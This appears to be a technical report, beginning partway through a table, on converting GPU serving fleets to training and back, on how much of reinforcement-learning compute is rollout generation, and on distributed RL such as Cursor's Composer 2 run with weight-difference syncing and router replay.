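| Connecting the GPUs to each other | 7 seconds for 11,520 GPUs; 17 for 16,000; about 200 for 98,000 | ByteDance; Meta |
| First training step | Up to several minutes, against about 20 seconds for later steps | Meta |

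At ByteDance, jobs on more than 100 GPUs typically took 6 to 7 minutes to start, and some took 15 or more. Loading the saved state can take much longer than the table suggests. One job on 384 machines took over 10 minutes to load its saved state and another 5 to prepare the data.

Training can't start until every machine is ready, so the slowest machine determines the start time. In a job on 11,520 GPUs, most servers installed one package in about 6 seconds, but some took up to 90 because more than a thousand servers had requested it at once. Another job, on 2,016 GPUs, failed before it started for the same reason. ByteDance halved its start-up times in tests by reusing a snapshot of the installed software, loading the most needed data first and reading saved states in parallel. A lab that expected to convert serving machines to training could install the training software on them in advance.

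Training also can't begin on the first server that becomes free. In an example from *TIDE* (2026), each of eight GPUs runs its own copy of a model for inference, but training needs two GPUs per copy. Some training software can start once the free GPUs have enough combined memory to hold the training state, then add more GPUs one at a time. For a trillion-weight model, holding that state takes at least 25 servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each, and working space requires additional memory.

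### Reaching a stable run

A job that has started may still run slowly or fail within hours. ByteDance's engineers started one 4,864-GPU job 26 times in 21 hours, including ten times for debugging. At 6 to 7 minutes each, the starts would have taken nearly three of those hours.

Serving machines may have faults that neither their users nor the usual hardware checks detect. *Guard* (Liu, Patni et al., 2026) describes "grey nodes" at Amazon, servers that pass the standard tests but slow down under a real training load. When a network card fails, for example, the communication software silently sends that GPU's traffic through another GPU's card. The server keeps working, but the second card carries twice the load, and in one job this lengthened every training step from 8.4 to 8.7 seconds. Heat can cause a larger slowdown. One GPU's clock speed fell 29%, from 1.93 to 1.38 gigahertz, when it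 warmed from 50°C to 77°C.

Short tests miss such faults because a GPU may overheat only after a long period of heavy work, and a network test can pass even after the traffic has changed route. Amazon therefore runs small jobs with realistic computing and communication on each server before admitting it to training, and keeps measuring it afterwards. This raised average utilisation of its training jobs by up to 1.7 times and reduced variation in step time between runs from 20% to 1%.

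The chance of including a bad server rises quickly with the size of the job. If 1% of a fleet's servers are slow, a job on ten randomly chosen servers has about a 10% chance of getting at least one. For a job on 500 servers, or 4,000 GPUs, the chance is over 99%.

New hardware needs especially careful checks. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that many training jobs on accelerators early in their working life failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation had begun. Machines that have served users for months should have fewer of these failures, though serving may not have tested the parts that training uses most.

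Some faults take much longer to find. In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Meta had 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silently corrupted data. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. An occasional wrong number from such a server can go unnoticed for months in serving, but in training it can spread to every copy of the model.

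Converting several thousand serving machines to training for the first time would therefore plausibly take a few days to a few weeks, even with a suitable network in place. A lab could shorten this by testing the machines for training when serving demand is low, long before it needs them. Later conversions should be quicker if the lab keeps the same machines together and tests any replacements.

### From training back to serving

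The operator usually starts by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the job can resume. A ByteDance model with 25 billion weights had checkpoints of about 400 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per weight. The software company Red Hat says that saving a checkpoint can take 5 to 15 minutes for models with more than 70 billion weights, if training pauses during the save. Wang (2023) describes a faster system that saves a copy in the machines' own memory at every step without slowing the training. This works well when a few machines fail, but if the operator takes back the whole group of machines, the job still has to move a copy elsewhere.

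The server then loads the serving software and the model. Ant Group measured 244 to 277 seconds for this step on eight H20 GPUs with GLM-5.2, a large language model whose compressed weights take up 373 gigabytes. If the company leaves the serving software running and keeps the weights in the server's ordinary memory while another job uses the GPUs, the model is ready again in 3 to 4 seconds. Preparing the copy in ordinary memory adds 80 to 108 seconds the first time the server releases its GPUs.

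Ant Group has used this arrangement to switch between inference jobs, but a training job might need the same memory. ByteDance's servers have 2.9 terabytes of ordinary memory for eight GPUs, so keeping a 373-gigabyte model there would leave plenty of room, unless the training job also moved much of its own state there.

Moving machines back to serving is easier than moving them to training because each replica can start work as soon as it has loaded the model. When half the replicas are ready, the fleet can answer half as many requests as it could at full size.

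### DeepSeek's daily rotation

DeepSeek describes its daily switching in "DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview", published in its public code repository *open-infra-index* and reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on all its nodes during the busy daytime hours and moved some of those nodes to research and training at night. Each node was a server with eight H800 GPUs. DeepSeek served the models in the same number formats it used for training.

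Over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025, DeepSeek's serving fleet used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. The average was about 51 nodes, or 18%, below the peak. Over the whole day, that difference amounts to about 9,800 GPU-hours, worth nearly $20,000 at the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed.

The average understates how many machines were free at once. If all the spare capacity fell within eight hours at night, DeepSeek could have used about 154 nodes, or 1,230 GPUs, during those hours. That is more than half of the 2,048 GPUs it used to train V3.

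At the speed of V3's training, training a large model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 million GPU-hours. The capacity that DeepSeek freed each day would still take about nine months to provide that much, even if switching took no time.

DeepSeek doesn't say which jobs ran at night. "Research and training" could mean hundreds of small experiments or part of one large run. The company also doesn't say how long the nodes took to switch, how they were grouped on the network or how many failed to return to serving in the morning. Its published figures cover a single day soon after R1 brought DeepSeek many new users, and the daily pattern may have changed since. They show that a lab moved a substantial part of its serving fleet every day, but not that it used those machines for pretraining.

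### Schedulers that lend machines

ByteDance had studied this kind of lending several years earlier. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022), published in 2023 as *Lyra*, presents a scheduler that lends idle inference servers to training jobs. In October 2020, one of ByteDance's inference clusters had about 4,000 GPUs. Nearly 95% of them were busy during a four-hour evening peak, 2.2 times as many as in the quietest period before dawn. Training jobs waited an average of 51 minutes for machines. In a simulation based on 15 days of real jobs, lending reduced the average wait to 37 minutes.

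When user traffic rose again, Lyra chose which servers to take back to interrupt as few training jobs as possible. Stopping a job, saving its state and restarting it elsewhere took 63 seconds on average in a test with 64 GPUs. But the jobs were small by current standards, and the median job finished about 13 minutes after it was submitted. ByteDance also served its models on weaker GPUs than it used for training, and at most 21% of the training jobs could run on any type of GPU. A modern lab that uses the same GPUs for serving and training avoids this restriction, but its largest jobs are much harder to interrupt.

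*Resilience-Aware Elastic Scaling for Cloud-Native Online DL Training on Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Tencent's more recent scheduler, WeFlex, which manages clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. From about midnight to 6 a.m., WeFlex takes spare GPUs from training jobs that continually update video recommendation models with new user data, and lends them to other work, including language-model training and fine-tuning. The recommendation training jobs follow the same daily cycle as serving, and their average GPU use varied between 39% and 92% over two days in March 2025. The lending raised the share of requested GPUs that other jobs received during those hours from about 40% to 65%.

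Changing the number of GPUs in one of Tencent's recommendation jobs normally interrupted it for 10 to 40 minutes or more. WeFlex reduced this to tens of seconds by restarting the job on its original machines, which still held its software and latest checkpoint. GPUs vary in reliability, and only 58% of them stayed available throughout one month, so WeFlex also tracks each GPU and returns it to the job that lent it. A job that borrows a machine gets 30 to 60 seconds' notice before losing it, so one that takes ten minutes to save a checkpoint would lose all its work since its previous checkpoint.

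How much of a serving fleet an operator can lend depends largely on how quickly the machines can return to serving. In a simulation, Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests to little-used models on 1,100 of Ant Group's H20 GPUs. An operator that waited one minute to confirm that a service was idle could lend 38% of the GPU time if models could return in 5 seconds. If returning took four minutes, the operator could lend less than 8%, even with the best waiting period for each service, because lending more would have made too many users wait too long. Both figures are upper limits, since the simulation assumed that some job could always use the free GPUs and ignored how they were grouped into servers.

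Half of the free periods in that simulation lasted about a minute or less, and each GPU had to return to its users about 99 times a day. But periods of at least an hour made up 59% of the free time. Ant Group's scheduler lends GPUs to other inference work, such as bulk requests and reinforcement learning rollouts, which can also use the short periods.

### Which jobs can use spare machines

Mancuso's *Recycling the World Computer* reports early results from an attempt to train language models on even less predictable capacity. Modal, a cloud company that promises customers a GPU in under a second, keeps spare machines ready for sudden demand. It used some of them to train models with a version of DiLoCo that can continue when machines become unavailable.

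In the slides for the talk, Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin estimate that Modal has about 300,000 idle GPU-hours a month on GPUs with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, roughly what DeepSeek's rotation would provide. But a job that borrows these GPUs must be ready to stop within tens or hundreds of milliseconds, and Modal can't count on fast links between its machines because some are in different regions or belong to different cloud companies.

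Modal's engineers recommend this capacity for jobs that divide into many independent parts, run on any GPU and restart easily. They rate protein folding and molecular simulation as the best fits. Bulk inference and synthetic data generation also rate well, though they have stricter hardware requirements. The engineers rate distributed language-model training lowest, with poor marks for hardware needs, tolerance of lost machines and communication.

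The DiLoCo experiment also ran into practical problems. The fault-tolerant training software did not work well with Modal's network connections, and charges for moving data out of the clouds rose sharply. At the end of the slides, the team goes back to inference and evolutionary algorithms, which test many variants of a solution and keep the best. Modal's machines are unusually scattered, so a lab with a few large serving sites could do better, but its training software would still have to handle machines leaving.

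Nightly slack is more predictable than Modal's, and a seven-minute start uses only about 1.5% of an eight-hour night. The changing group of machines is a harder problem for a long synchronous run. At the speed of V3's training, a run on 15 trillion tokens would take about 55 days on 2,048 GPUs that were always available. If the same GPUs were available for only eight hours a night, it would take about 164 nights and as many restarts. Every restart could bring in an untested server or leave the job with too few machines to hold the model, and the run would have to stop whenever daytime demand rose early.

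This gets much worse when free periods are shorter and less regular. In the Ant Group simulation, if an operator lent out a service's GPUs only after the service had been idle for half an hour, about 27% of the GPU time would be free, in periods averaging about 2.3 hours. The 27% doesn't allow for users' waiting times. If the services became busy at different times, a training job spread over the GPUs of 20 such services, about 100 in all, would lose some of them about every 7 minutes, and a large training job can take that long to start.

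Experiments suit these conditions far better. A researcher comparing 50 settings on a small model can run 50 separate jobs, each on one or a few servers. The scheduler can start each job as soon as there is room, and when a server goes back to serving users, only the job on that server has to stop. Jobs that finish within a night never need to move their state to other machines. Testing finished models, preparing data and fine-tuning small models suit these conditions for the same reasons.

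A long run could use nightly capacity if a permanent group of machines trained all day and other groups joined it at night, as in Google's simulation of Decoupled DiLoCo. It is simpler to keep the long run on the training cluster and move other work to the serving fleet at night. If experiments take up 20% of a lab's training cluster and half of that work can move to the serving fleet, the long run can use another 10% of the cluster.

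## How much of reinforcement learning is inference

Reinforcement learning (RL) spends much of its time generating rollouts, which are the model's attempts at tasks. A serving fleet can already do this work, whereas long pretraining runs make poor use of machines that are only intermittently available. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes inference at deployment, which answers users, from inference during training, which generates data for a model to learn from. The chips do nearly the same work in both cases.

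### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL run repeats the same cycle many times. Serving machines can do some of its stages as they are.

| Stage | What happens | Can a serving machine do it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks go out | A controller sends a batch of tasks to the machines running the model | Yes |
| Rollouts | The current model makes several attempts at each task | Yes, if its software also records the probability of each token |
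| Environments respond | A sandbox runs the model's code, or a database answers its query | This work runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) |
| Scoring | A test suite, an answer checker or another model grades each attempt | Yes, if the grader is a model; other graders mostly run on CPUs |
| Learning | The learner computes gradients and updates the weights | No; this needs training software, the full training state and a fast network |
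| Weight synchronisation | The learner sends the new weights to the generating machines | Yes, if its software can load new weights without restarting |

During a rollout, the model's output alternates with responses from the environment. A coding model may write a command, wait for the result and continue, hundreds of times. The coding-tool company Cursor trains its models on such tasks, and its *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that some rollouts are hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

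The model makes several attempts at each task so that the learner can compare them. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes the method that DeepSeek used for its R1 model, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its usual form gives attempt i, with score rᵢ, an advantage of:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the learner makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the learner has no difference to learn from. Some systems discard such groups, so the model generates more tokens than the learner uses.

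### Arithmetic and chip time

With N weights in use, generating a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it about 6N, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic if the learner uses every token once. Its share of chip time is larger because decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. With k tokens generated for each one the learner uses, and utilisation of u for generation and v for learning:

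generation's share of chip time = (2k / u) / (2k / u + 6 / v)

The utilisation figures in the table are assumptions, as are the values of k.

| Tokens generated per token used | Utilisation in generation | Utilisation in learning | Generation's share of arithmetic | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 40% | 25% | 63% |
| 4 | 8% | 40% | 57% | 87% |
| 1 | 4% | 40% | 25% | 77% |
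| 1 | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 8% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

An H100 serving a simple dense model needs about 300 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy, so 8% utilisation corresponds to about 24 simultaneous rollouts. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5 to 20% utilisation for RL as a whole and 15 to 35% for pretraining. The table's first two rows imply overall RL utilisation of 20% and 12%, both within the RL range, though 20% is at the top of it.

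The formula leaves out attention, grading, and a forward pass that many systems run to recalculate each token's probability before learning. Counting that pass at 40% utilisation would lower the first row's 63% to 56%.

Most published measurements are close to the first row. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that rollouts took 64% of step time on average for a model with 7 billion weights, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65 to 72%. In *TAILROLL* (2026), with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in a step, or 62%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% with the same limit. At the low end, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50% for a model with 1.5 billion weights on four older GPUs. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour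 and Assuncao, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70%, about 85% and, for very long outputs, over 90%.

These are shares of elapsed time. They are also shares of GPU time, including idle time, where the same GPUs alternate between generating and learning. The results don't confirm the assumed 8% and 40%, because most of the models are far smaller than frontier models and other pairs of values would fit the results equally well. But they suggest that a quarter is much too low an estimate of the share of RL hardware used for inference.

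Generation's share of each step also depends on the method. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model on 64 H200s, where learning took 104 to 115 seconds per step however many rollouts the researchers drew, so drawing more rollouts raised generation's share. Faster generation lowers that share. In the experiments on speculative decoding, generation fell from 134 to 87 seconds in one setting and from 100 to 57 in the other, while learning still took about 31 seconds. Generation's share of the step fell to roughly 63% and 52%.

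### Slow rollouts and TIDE

In synchronous RL, the learner waits for every rollout in the batch before it updates the weights, so a few long rollouts can delay the whole cluster. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, *EfficientRollout* reports that half the requests in one step finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. For three-quarters of that time, the GPUs were either working on the last 1% of requests or idle.

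*TIDE*, published in November 2026, measures this waste on servers with four or eight GPUs. Between 13% and 30% of GPU time was idle, and GPUs that were decoding only a few remaining rollouts wasted up to another 10%. Its remedy is to start computing the gradient for a batch before the last rollout finishes. This works because the batch's gradient is the sum of the gradients for its rollouts, as long as the weights stay fixed until the sum is complete.

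Each GPU in TIDE can therefore change jobs within one step:

1. All the GPUs begin by generating rollouts.
2. When a GPU has only a few unfinished rollouts, the software moves them to the least busy GPU. It sends the text so far, and the receiving GPU rereads it.
3. The freed GPU loads training state from the server's ordinary memory and starts learning from groups of attempts that have finished.
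4. After the last rollout, the learner combines the gradients, updates the weights and sends them to the generating software. All the GPUs then go back to generating.

The best moment to switch GPUs from generation to training varies between tasks. If they switch too early, the learner runs out of finished rollouts. The software therefore switches them a little earlier at each step until the learner runs out, and then a little later.

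| Task and model | GPUs | Speed compared with taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 7 billion weights | 8 H200s | 1.36 times |
| Database queries, 7 billion weights | 4 L40Ss | 1.21 times |
| Mathematics, 8 billion weights | 4 H100s | 1.17 times |
| Mathematics, 8 billion weights | 8 H200s | 1.16 times |

In a separate test of the mathematics task on eight H200s, changing roles alone made the run only 1.03 times as fast. Dividing the learning work more evenly raised this to 1.12, and moving unfinished rollouts between GPUs raised it to 1.20.

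These GPUs can switch quickly because both sets of software stay loaded and the training state is already in the same server. Moving state in and out took at most 3.6% of GPU time, even when the GPUs simply took turns. A distant serving machine has neither advantage. A trillion-weight model would also need at least 25 eight-GPU servers to be free at the same time before any of them could start training.

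### Outdated weights and lost quality

Asynchronous RL removes the wait by letting some machines generate while others learn. It suits a serving fleet better because the generating machines don't have to stop whenever the learner does. But the learner keeps changing the weights, so the rollouts it receives come from an older version of the model.

*SortedRL* reports that one round of rollouts with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model usually takes 15 to 20 minutes. If the learner updates the weights every two minutes, a rollout that takes this long will finish about eight to ten updates after the weights it started with. The machines generating rollouts can load new weights partway through, but then a single rollout contains text from several versions of the model.

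The usual learning rule assumes that the current model wrote the attempts. To correct for an older author, the learner compares the probability that each model gives to a token:

w = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it

If the current model is twice as likely to write the token, w is 2 and the token should count double. Large values of w make training erratic, so most methods limit how much any one token can change the model, often once w leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. With very old rollouts, many tokens reach the limit and contribute little to training, although the lab has paid to generate them.

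The evidence on lost quality is mixed. *TIDE* warns that stale rollouts change what the model learns from and can make training unstable, but it measures speed rather than lost quality. AReaL, an asynchronous system from 2025, limits the age of rollouts and adapts the learning rule, and its reported final scores on mathematics and coding were at least as good as those from synchronous training. Cursor also used asynchronous RL for Composer 2, a commercial coding model, so staleness is evidently tolerable in at least some large runs. It is much less clear how many updates of delay a frontier model can tolerate, and the limit probably depends on the task and on how fast the weights are changing.

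Some synchronous methods also have a quality problem. RollPacker, which *TIDE* uses for comparison, starts more rollouts than it needs, trains on the fastest ones and leaves the rest for a later step. This saves time but skews each batch towards short rollouts. *TAILROLL* reduced the time per step by 22% in the test with long answers, and in a separate 300-step run its final reward was comparable to that of ordinary training.

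### When two programs disagree about the same model

Even with identical weights, serving software and training software can give slightly different probabilities for the same token, because they add numbers in different orders and may use different number formats. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can also route a token to a different expert. Gholipour and Assuncao list agreement between the two calculations as a requirement for RL, because the learner would otherwise treat rounding errors as differences between models.

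Small errors can matter in long rollouts. Suppose the two programs' probabilities differ by 0.1% on every token. If the errors fall randomly in both directions, the probability of a 10,000-token rollout will typically be off by about 10%. If they all fall in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of about 22,000. This is one reason many methods correct each token separately instead of multiplying the corrections over a whole rollout.

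A lab can recalculate the probabilities with its training software, which takes an extra forward pass. It can then measure how much the two programs' probabilities differ, and correct for the difference or drop the worst tokens. The lab can also make both programs use the same number format and the same experts. Users of a serving fleet would rarely notice any of these differences, so good answers to customers don't prove that a machine is ready to generate rollouts.

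### Environments and the learner

RL needs CPUs as well as GPUs. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Cursor as saying that training an earlier model to use its tools required running hundreds of thousands of sandboxed coding environments at once. If 200,000 environments each kept one CPU core busy, they would use all the cores in about 1,800 of the eight-GPU servers from TIDE's H200 tests, which had 112 cores each. The actual number of cores needed could be much lower, because many environments are idle while the model writes, or higher for tasks that involve building large programs.

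Environments exchange mostly text with the model, so they can run on ordinary cloud machines elsewhere. But a slow environment delays its rollout, and the GPU must either keep the rollout's KV cache in memory during the wait or recompute it from the text afterward. Mathematics problems avoid this delay because a short program can check the answer at the end.

The learner is harder to move. For a trillion-weight model, it might occupy 256 GPUs on a fast network, like one of Moonshot's blocks. Such a learner would keep about 430 generating GPUs of the same type busy under the assumptions behind the 63% figure, or about 1,700 under those behind the 87% figure. A lab that added 10,000 serving GPUs would also need a bigger learner, or the rollouts would wait in a queue and go stale. The lab could instead use the surplus to make more attempts at each task and keep the most informative, but at some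 point extra attempts add little.

### How much of frontier training is reinforcement learning

A serving fleet can take over much of RL, but how much that helps with a whole training run depends on RL's share of the run. Leading labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes. Epoch AI describes the data on scaling RL as thin.

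RL's share of training compute has probably risen. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that labs generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining. It later reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and attributed 18 months of improvement to post-training and more RL compute. When a lab reuses a base model, nearly all the new training compute goes into post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still calls post-training "moderately compute-intensive".

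The highest published figure comes from Cursor, which says 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and RL. The rest went into the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If K2.5 took at least 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, the amount for a run the size of Kimi K2's, Cursor used at least 1.6 × 10²⁵. But the 85% includes further pretraining, so RL's share was lower. Cursor also started from a model that took fairly little compute to train, and a lab that pretrains a larger one would have a lower RL share for the same amount of RL.

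Anthropic has published a total without a breakdown. IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations. The forum user backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish later confirmed that the total includes RL. Someone replied there that the statement covers most models, not all, so the largest may have taken more.

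Other Anthropic data show the effect of training after pretraining, but not how much compute it used. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Most of that improvement must have come after pretraining, though better methods and data could explain it as well as more compute could.

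Experiments on very small models suggest that the best share of compute to give RL grows with the total compute budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that this share rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. With a small budget, the model was too weak to learn much from its own attempts, so pretraining was the better use of compute. Frontier models are tens of thousands of times larger, so the direction of the trend is more informative than the percentages.

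A plausible range for a frontier model today is 10 to 50% of all training operations, with 30% as a central guess. Some models may well fall outside this range. The next table converts these shares into chip time, assuming 40% utilisation in pretraining. The lower figure in each range applies if the learner uses every token, and the higher figure applies if it uses one in four.

| RL's share of training operations | RL's share of chip time | Generation's share of all training chip time |
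|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18–27% | 11–23% |
| 30% | 46–58% | 29–51% |
| 50% | 67–77% | 42–67% |

The central guess is that generating rollouts would take 30% to 50% of the chip time for the whole training run. Serving machines can also generate synthetic data for pretraining. Forethought describes a model generating many proofs and programs, and a checker selecting the good ones to train the next model. Stale weights matter much less here because the new model isn't learning from its own recent attempts.

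### Rollouts on inference-specialised accelerators

A chip that can't run a backward pass can still generate rollouts if it runs the current weights, returns token probabilities and accepts frequent weight updates. *TIDE* notes that separate pools of machines let a lab use different hardware for generation and learning. Chips designed for decoding suit most rollout generation because, as *SortedRL* explains, memory bandwidth usually limits rollouts just as it limits serving.

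Number formats are the main complication. If the chip runs 4-bit weights while the learner works in 16 bits, the two are in effect running slightly different models. The learner can apply the same 4-bit rounding during its forward pass, which removes much of the difference but complicates training. A lab that solved this problem would benefit from using OpenAI's Jalapeño, which is four times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic.

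Groq's chips might suit the narrower job of finishing the last slow rollouts in a batch, which requires fast output for only a few requests. A lab could move those rollouts as text, as TIDE does, and let ordinary GPUs start training. The gain would have to justify keeping several racks loaded with the latest weights.

Google recommends its TPU 8i for RL, and Microsoft plans to use Maia 200 for it, but these are intended uses rather than completed frontier runs. In practice, Ant Group's scheduler lends H20s for rollouts. The H20 is a cut-down H100 rather than a purpose-built inference chip, but it decodes well and trains slowly, so it is much better suited to generating rollouts than to training on them.

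## Reinforcement learning on distant and borrowed serving machines

Every machine that generates rollouts needs the learner's new weights after each update. At 8 bits per weight, a full copy of a trillion-weight model is about a terabyte and takes over 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. The machines may also be busy serving users, or their owner may want them back halfway through a rollout. Systems published since 2025 have dealt with each of these problems, and one company has used such a system to train a commercial model with over a trillion weights.

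### Sending only the weights that changed

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, compared models before and after single steps of RL and found that about 99% of the weights kept exactly the same 16-bit value. The learner computed adjustments for nearly all the weights, but most were too small to change the 16-bit values.

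Rounding can hide small weight updates from the machines generating rollouts. The learner keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight, but the model usually runs on a 16-bit version in the BF16 format. A weight w has to change by more than roughly |w|/256 before its BF16 value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical RL update changes a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 updates in the same direction to change the BF16 value. The small changes aren't lost, because they accumulate in the master copy.

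The learner can therefore send only the changed values and their positions. The receiving machine overwrites those weights and has exactly the same 16-bit model as if it had downloaded a full copy. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also compresses the positions by storing the gaps between successive changed weights, each of which usually fits in a single byte. For a model with 8 billion weights, each update shrank from about 16 gigabytes to 202 megabytes.

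Most of a model's weights seem to stay the same from one training step to the next, across a range of models. Miahi and Belilovsky tested five models with up to 7 billion weights and found that over 98% of the weights stayed the same even in the steps that changed the most. Ruan and colleagues found that 1.85% of the weights changed in a model with 72 billion weights, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reported that about 99% were unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky still found over 98% unchanged between versions of a model eight steps apart, so a machine that misses a few updates can catch up with a fairly small download.

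The saving depends on RL's low learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. Ruan and colleagues put it at about a hundredth of the rate in pretraining, where far more weights would change at every step. Labs are unlikely to raise it much, because training became unstable in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments at less than twice the usual rate. Their explanation also assumes the Adam optimiser, and they warn that other optimisers may behave differently.

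### Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the largest of these runs. Cursor took Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, pretrained it further on code, and then trained it with RL on realistic programming tasks. The learner ran in one cluster, while Fireworks AI, which serves models for other businesses, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe.

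These clusters needed no direct connection to the learner. The weights travelled through ordinary cloud storage:

1. After each training step, every GPU in the learner compares its part of the weights with the version it last uploaded.
2. It compresses the difference and uploads it to shared storage. All the GPUs upload at once, which makes full use of the cluster's outgoing bandwidth.
3. Each inference cluster downloads the differences, with its replicas sharing the work, and rebuilds the new weights.
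4. The inference software swaps in the new weights, and unfinished rollouts continue with them.

The learner keeps training in the meantime. Cursor puts the compressed differences at "a handful of gigabytes" per step. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an average of 22 gigabytes for a 1,100-gigabyte model, or about 2%. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the difference might be 20 times smaller than the model, which would be about 50 gigabytes. The figures may refer to different runs or number formats, but even 50 gigabytes would cross a 10-gigabit link in 40 seconds.

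Fireworks AI also occasionally sends a full copy. Over 50 steps, its method reduced the total transfer by about 94%, which implies a full copy roughly every 25 steps.

According to Dzhulgakov, a training step took 5 to 15 minutes, and new weights usually reached the distant clusters in under a minute. Generation paused for about 30 seconds, or 3 to 10% of a step, while the inference software swapped in the weights.

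Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the model's training run used four clusters far apart. He said that when few people were using the previous model, Composer 1.5, Cursor took some of the GPUs serving it to speed up training. Fireworks AI also describes training and production traffic sharing the same GPUs on a product page. This is good evidence that a company can use part of an active serving fleet to train a trillion-parameter model. But neither company says how many GPUs Cursor borrowed, for how long, or how much time they saved.

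Running the learner separately from the inference and environment services also helped protect it from their failures. Cursor reports that many partial or complete outages of those services did not bring down the training job.

### Keeping the experts and the arithmetic consistent

Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so rounding differences can change which experts a token uses. In Dzhulgakov's example, a token uses expert 7 during the rollout, but the learner picks expert 9 for the same token and so adjusts an expert that did not contribute to the result.

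Cursor prevented this with router replay. The inference software records which experts each token used in each layer and sends the list back with the rollout. The learner then uses the same experts in its forward pass. Its router still calculates a score for each expert, so the router can keep learning. However, if the router gives a recorded expert a very low score, the learner replaces that expert with one of the router's choices. This replacement reduced the largest disagreements between the inference software and the learner.

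Dzhulgakov describes the extra information as very small, which is true for one token but not for a large set of rollouts. The model has about 60 layers with experts and uses 8 experts in each, so listing the expert choices at 2 bytes each takes about a kilobyte per token. For a thousand rollouts of 100,000 tokens each, that is about 100 gigabytes to send back before compression, more than the new weights sent the other way. The rollouts finish at different times, which spreads out the traffic, but a lab planning its network links would still have to account for it.

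The two programs also had to round numbers in the same way. To make inference fast, Cursor ran the experts in a 4-bit format, and the learner used the same format in its forward pass. For stability, Cursor used 8 bits in the backward pass, which only the learner runs. Training broke down after about a hundred steps when Cursor used a faster, approximate form of division to convert numbers to 4 bits. A serving fleet with several kinds of accelerator would need matching arithmetic on each, or a way to correct for the differences.

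Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. Some of that gain came from the further pretraining, and Cursor hasn't published the result of a similar run in a single cluster, so outsiders can't tell whether using distant machines reduced the model's quality.

### Generating rollouts on GPUs that are serving users

Borrowing whole GPUs works when demand falls for hours, but serving machines also have idle moments within a busy day. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba that uses these moments. It keeps two models on the same GPU, one answering users and the other generating rollouts.

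To estimate how much capacity might be free, the researchers replayed a day of recorded requests on eight H800 GPUs running a model with 8 billion weights. The GPUs used an average of 18.9% of their computing capacity and 14.3% of their memory. These figures don't measure a production fleet, because they depend on how many GPUs the researchers assigned to the traffic. Operators have a reason to keep spare capacity because requests arrive in bursts. In one five-minute window of a Microsoft trace, the busiest second had 4.2 times the average traffic.

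Moving a whole GPU back and forth is too slow for such bursts. A test with another system, ServerlessLLM, set a target of giving 99% of the smaller model's users their first token within half a second. Reaching 99% took 1.17 seconds because the GPUs had to reload the serving model whenever traffic rose.

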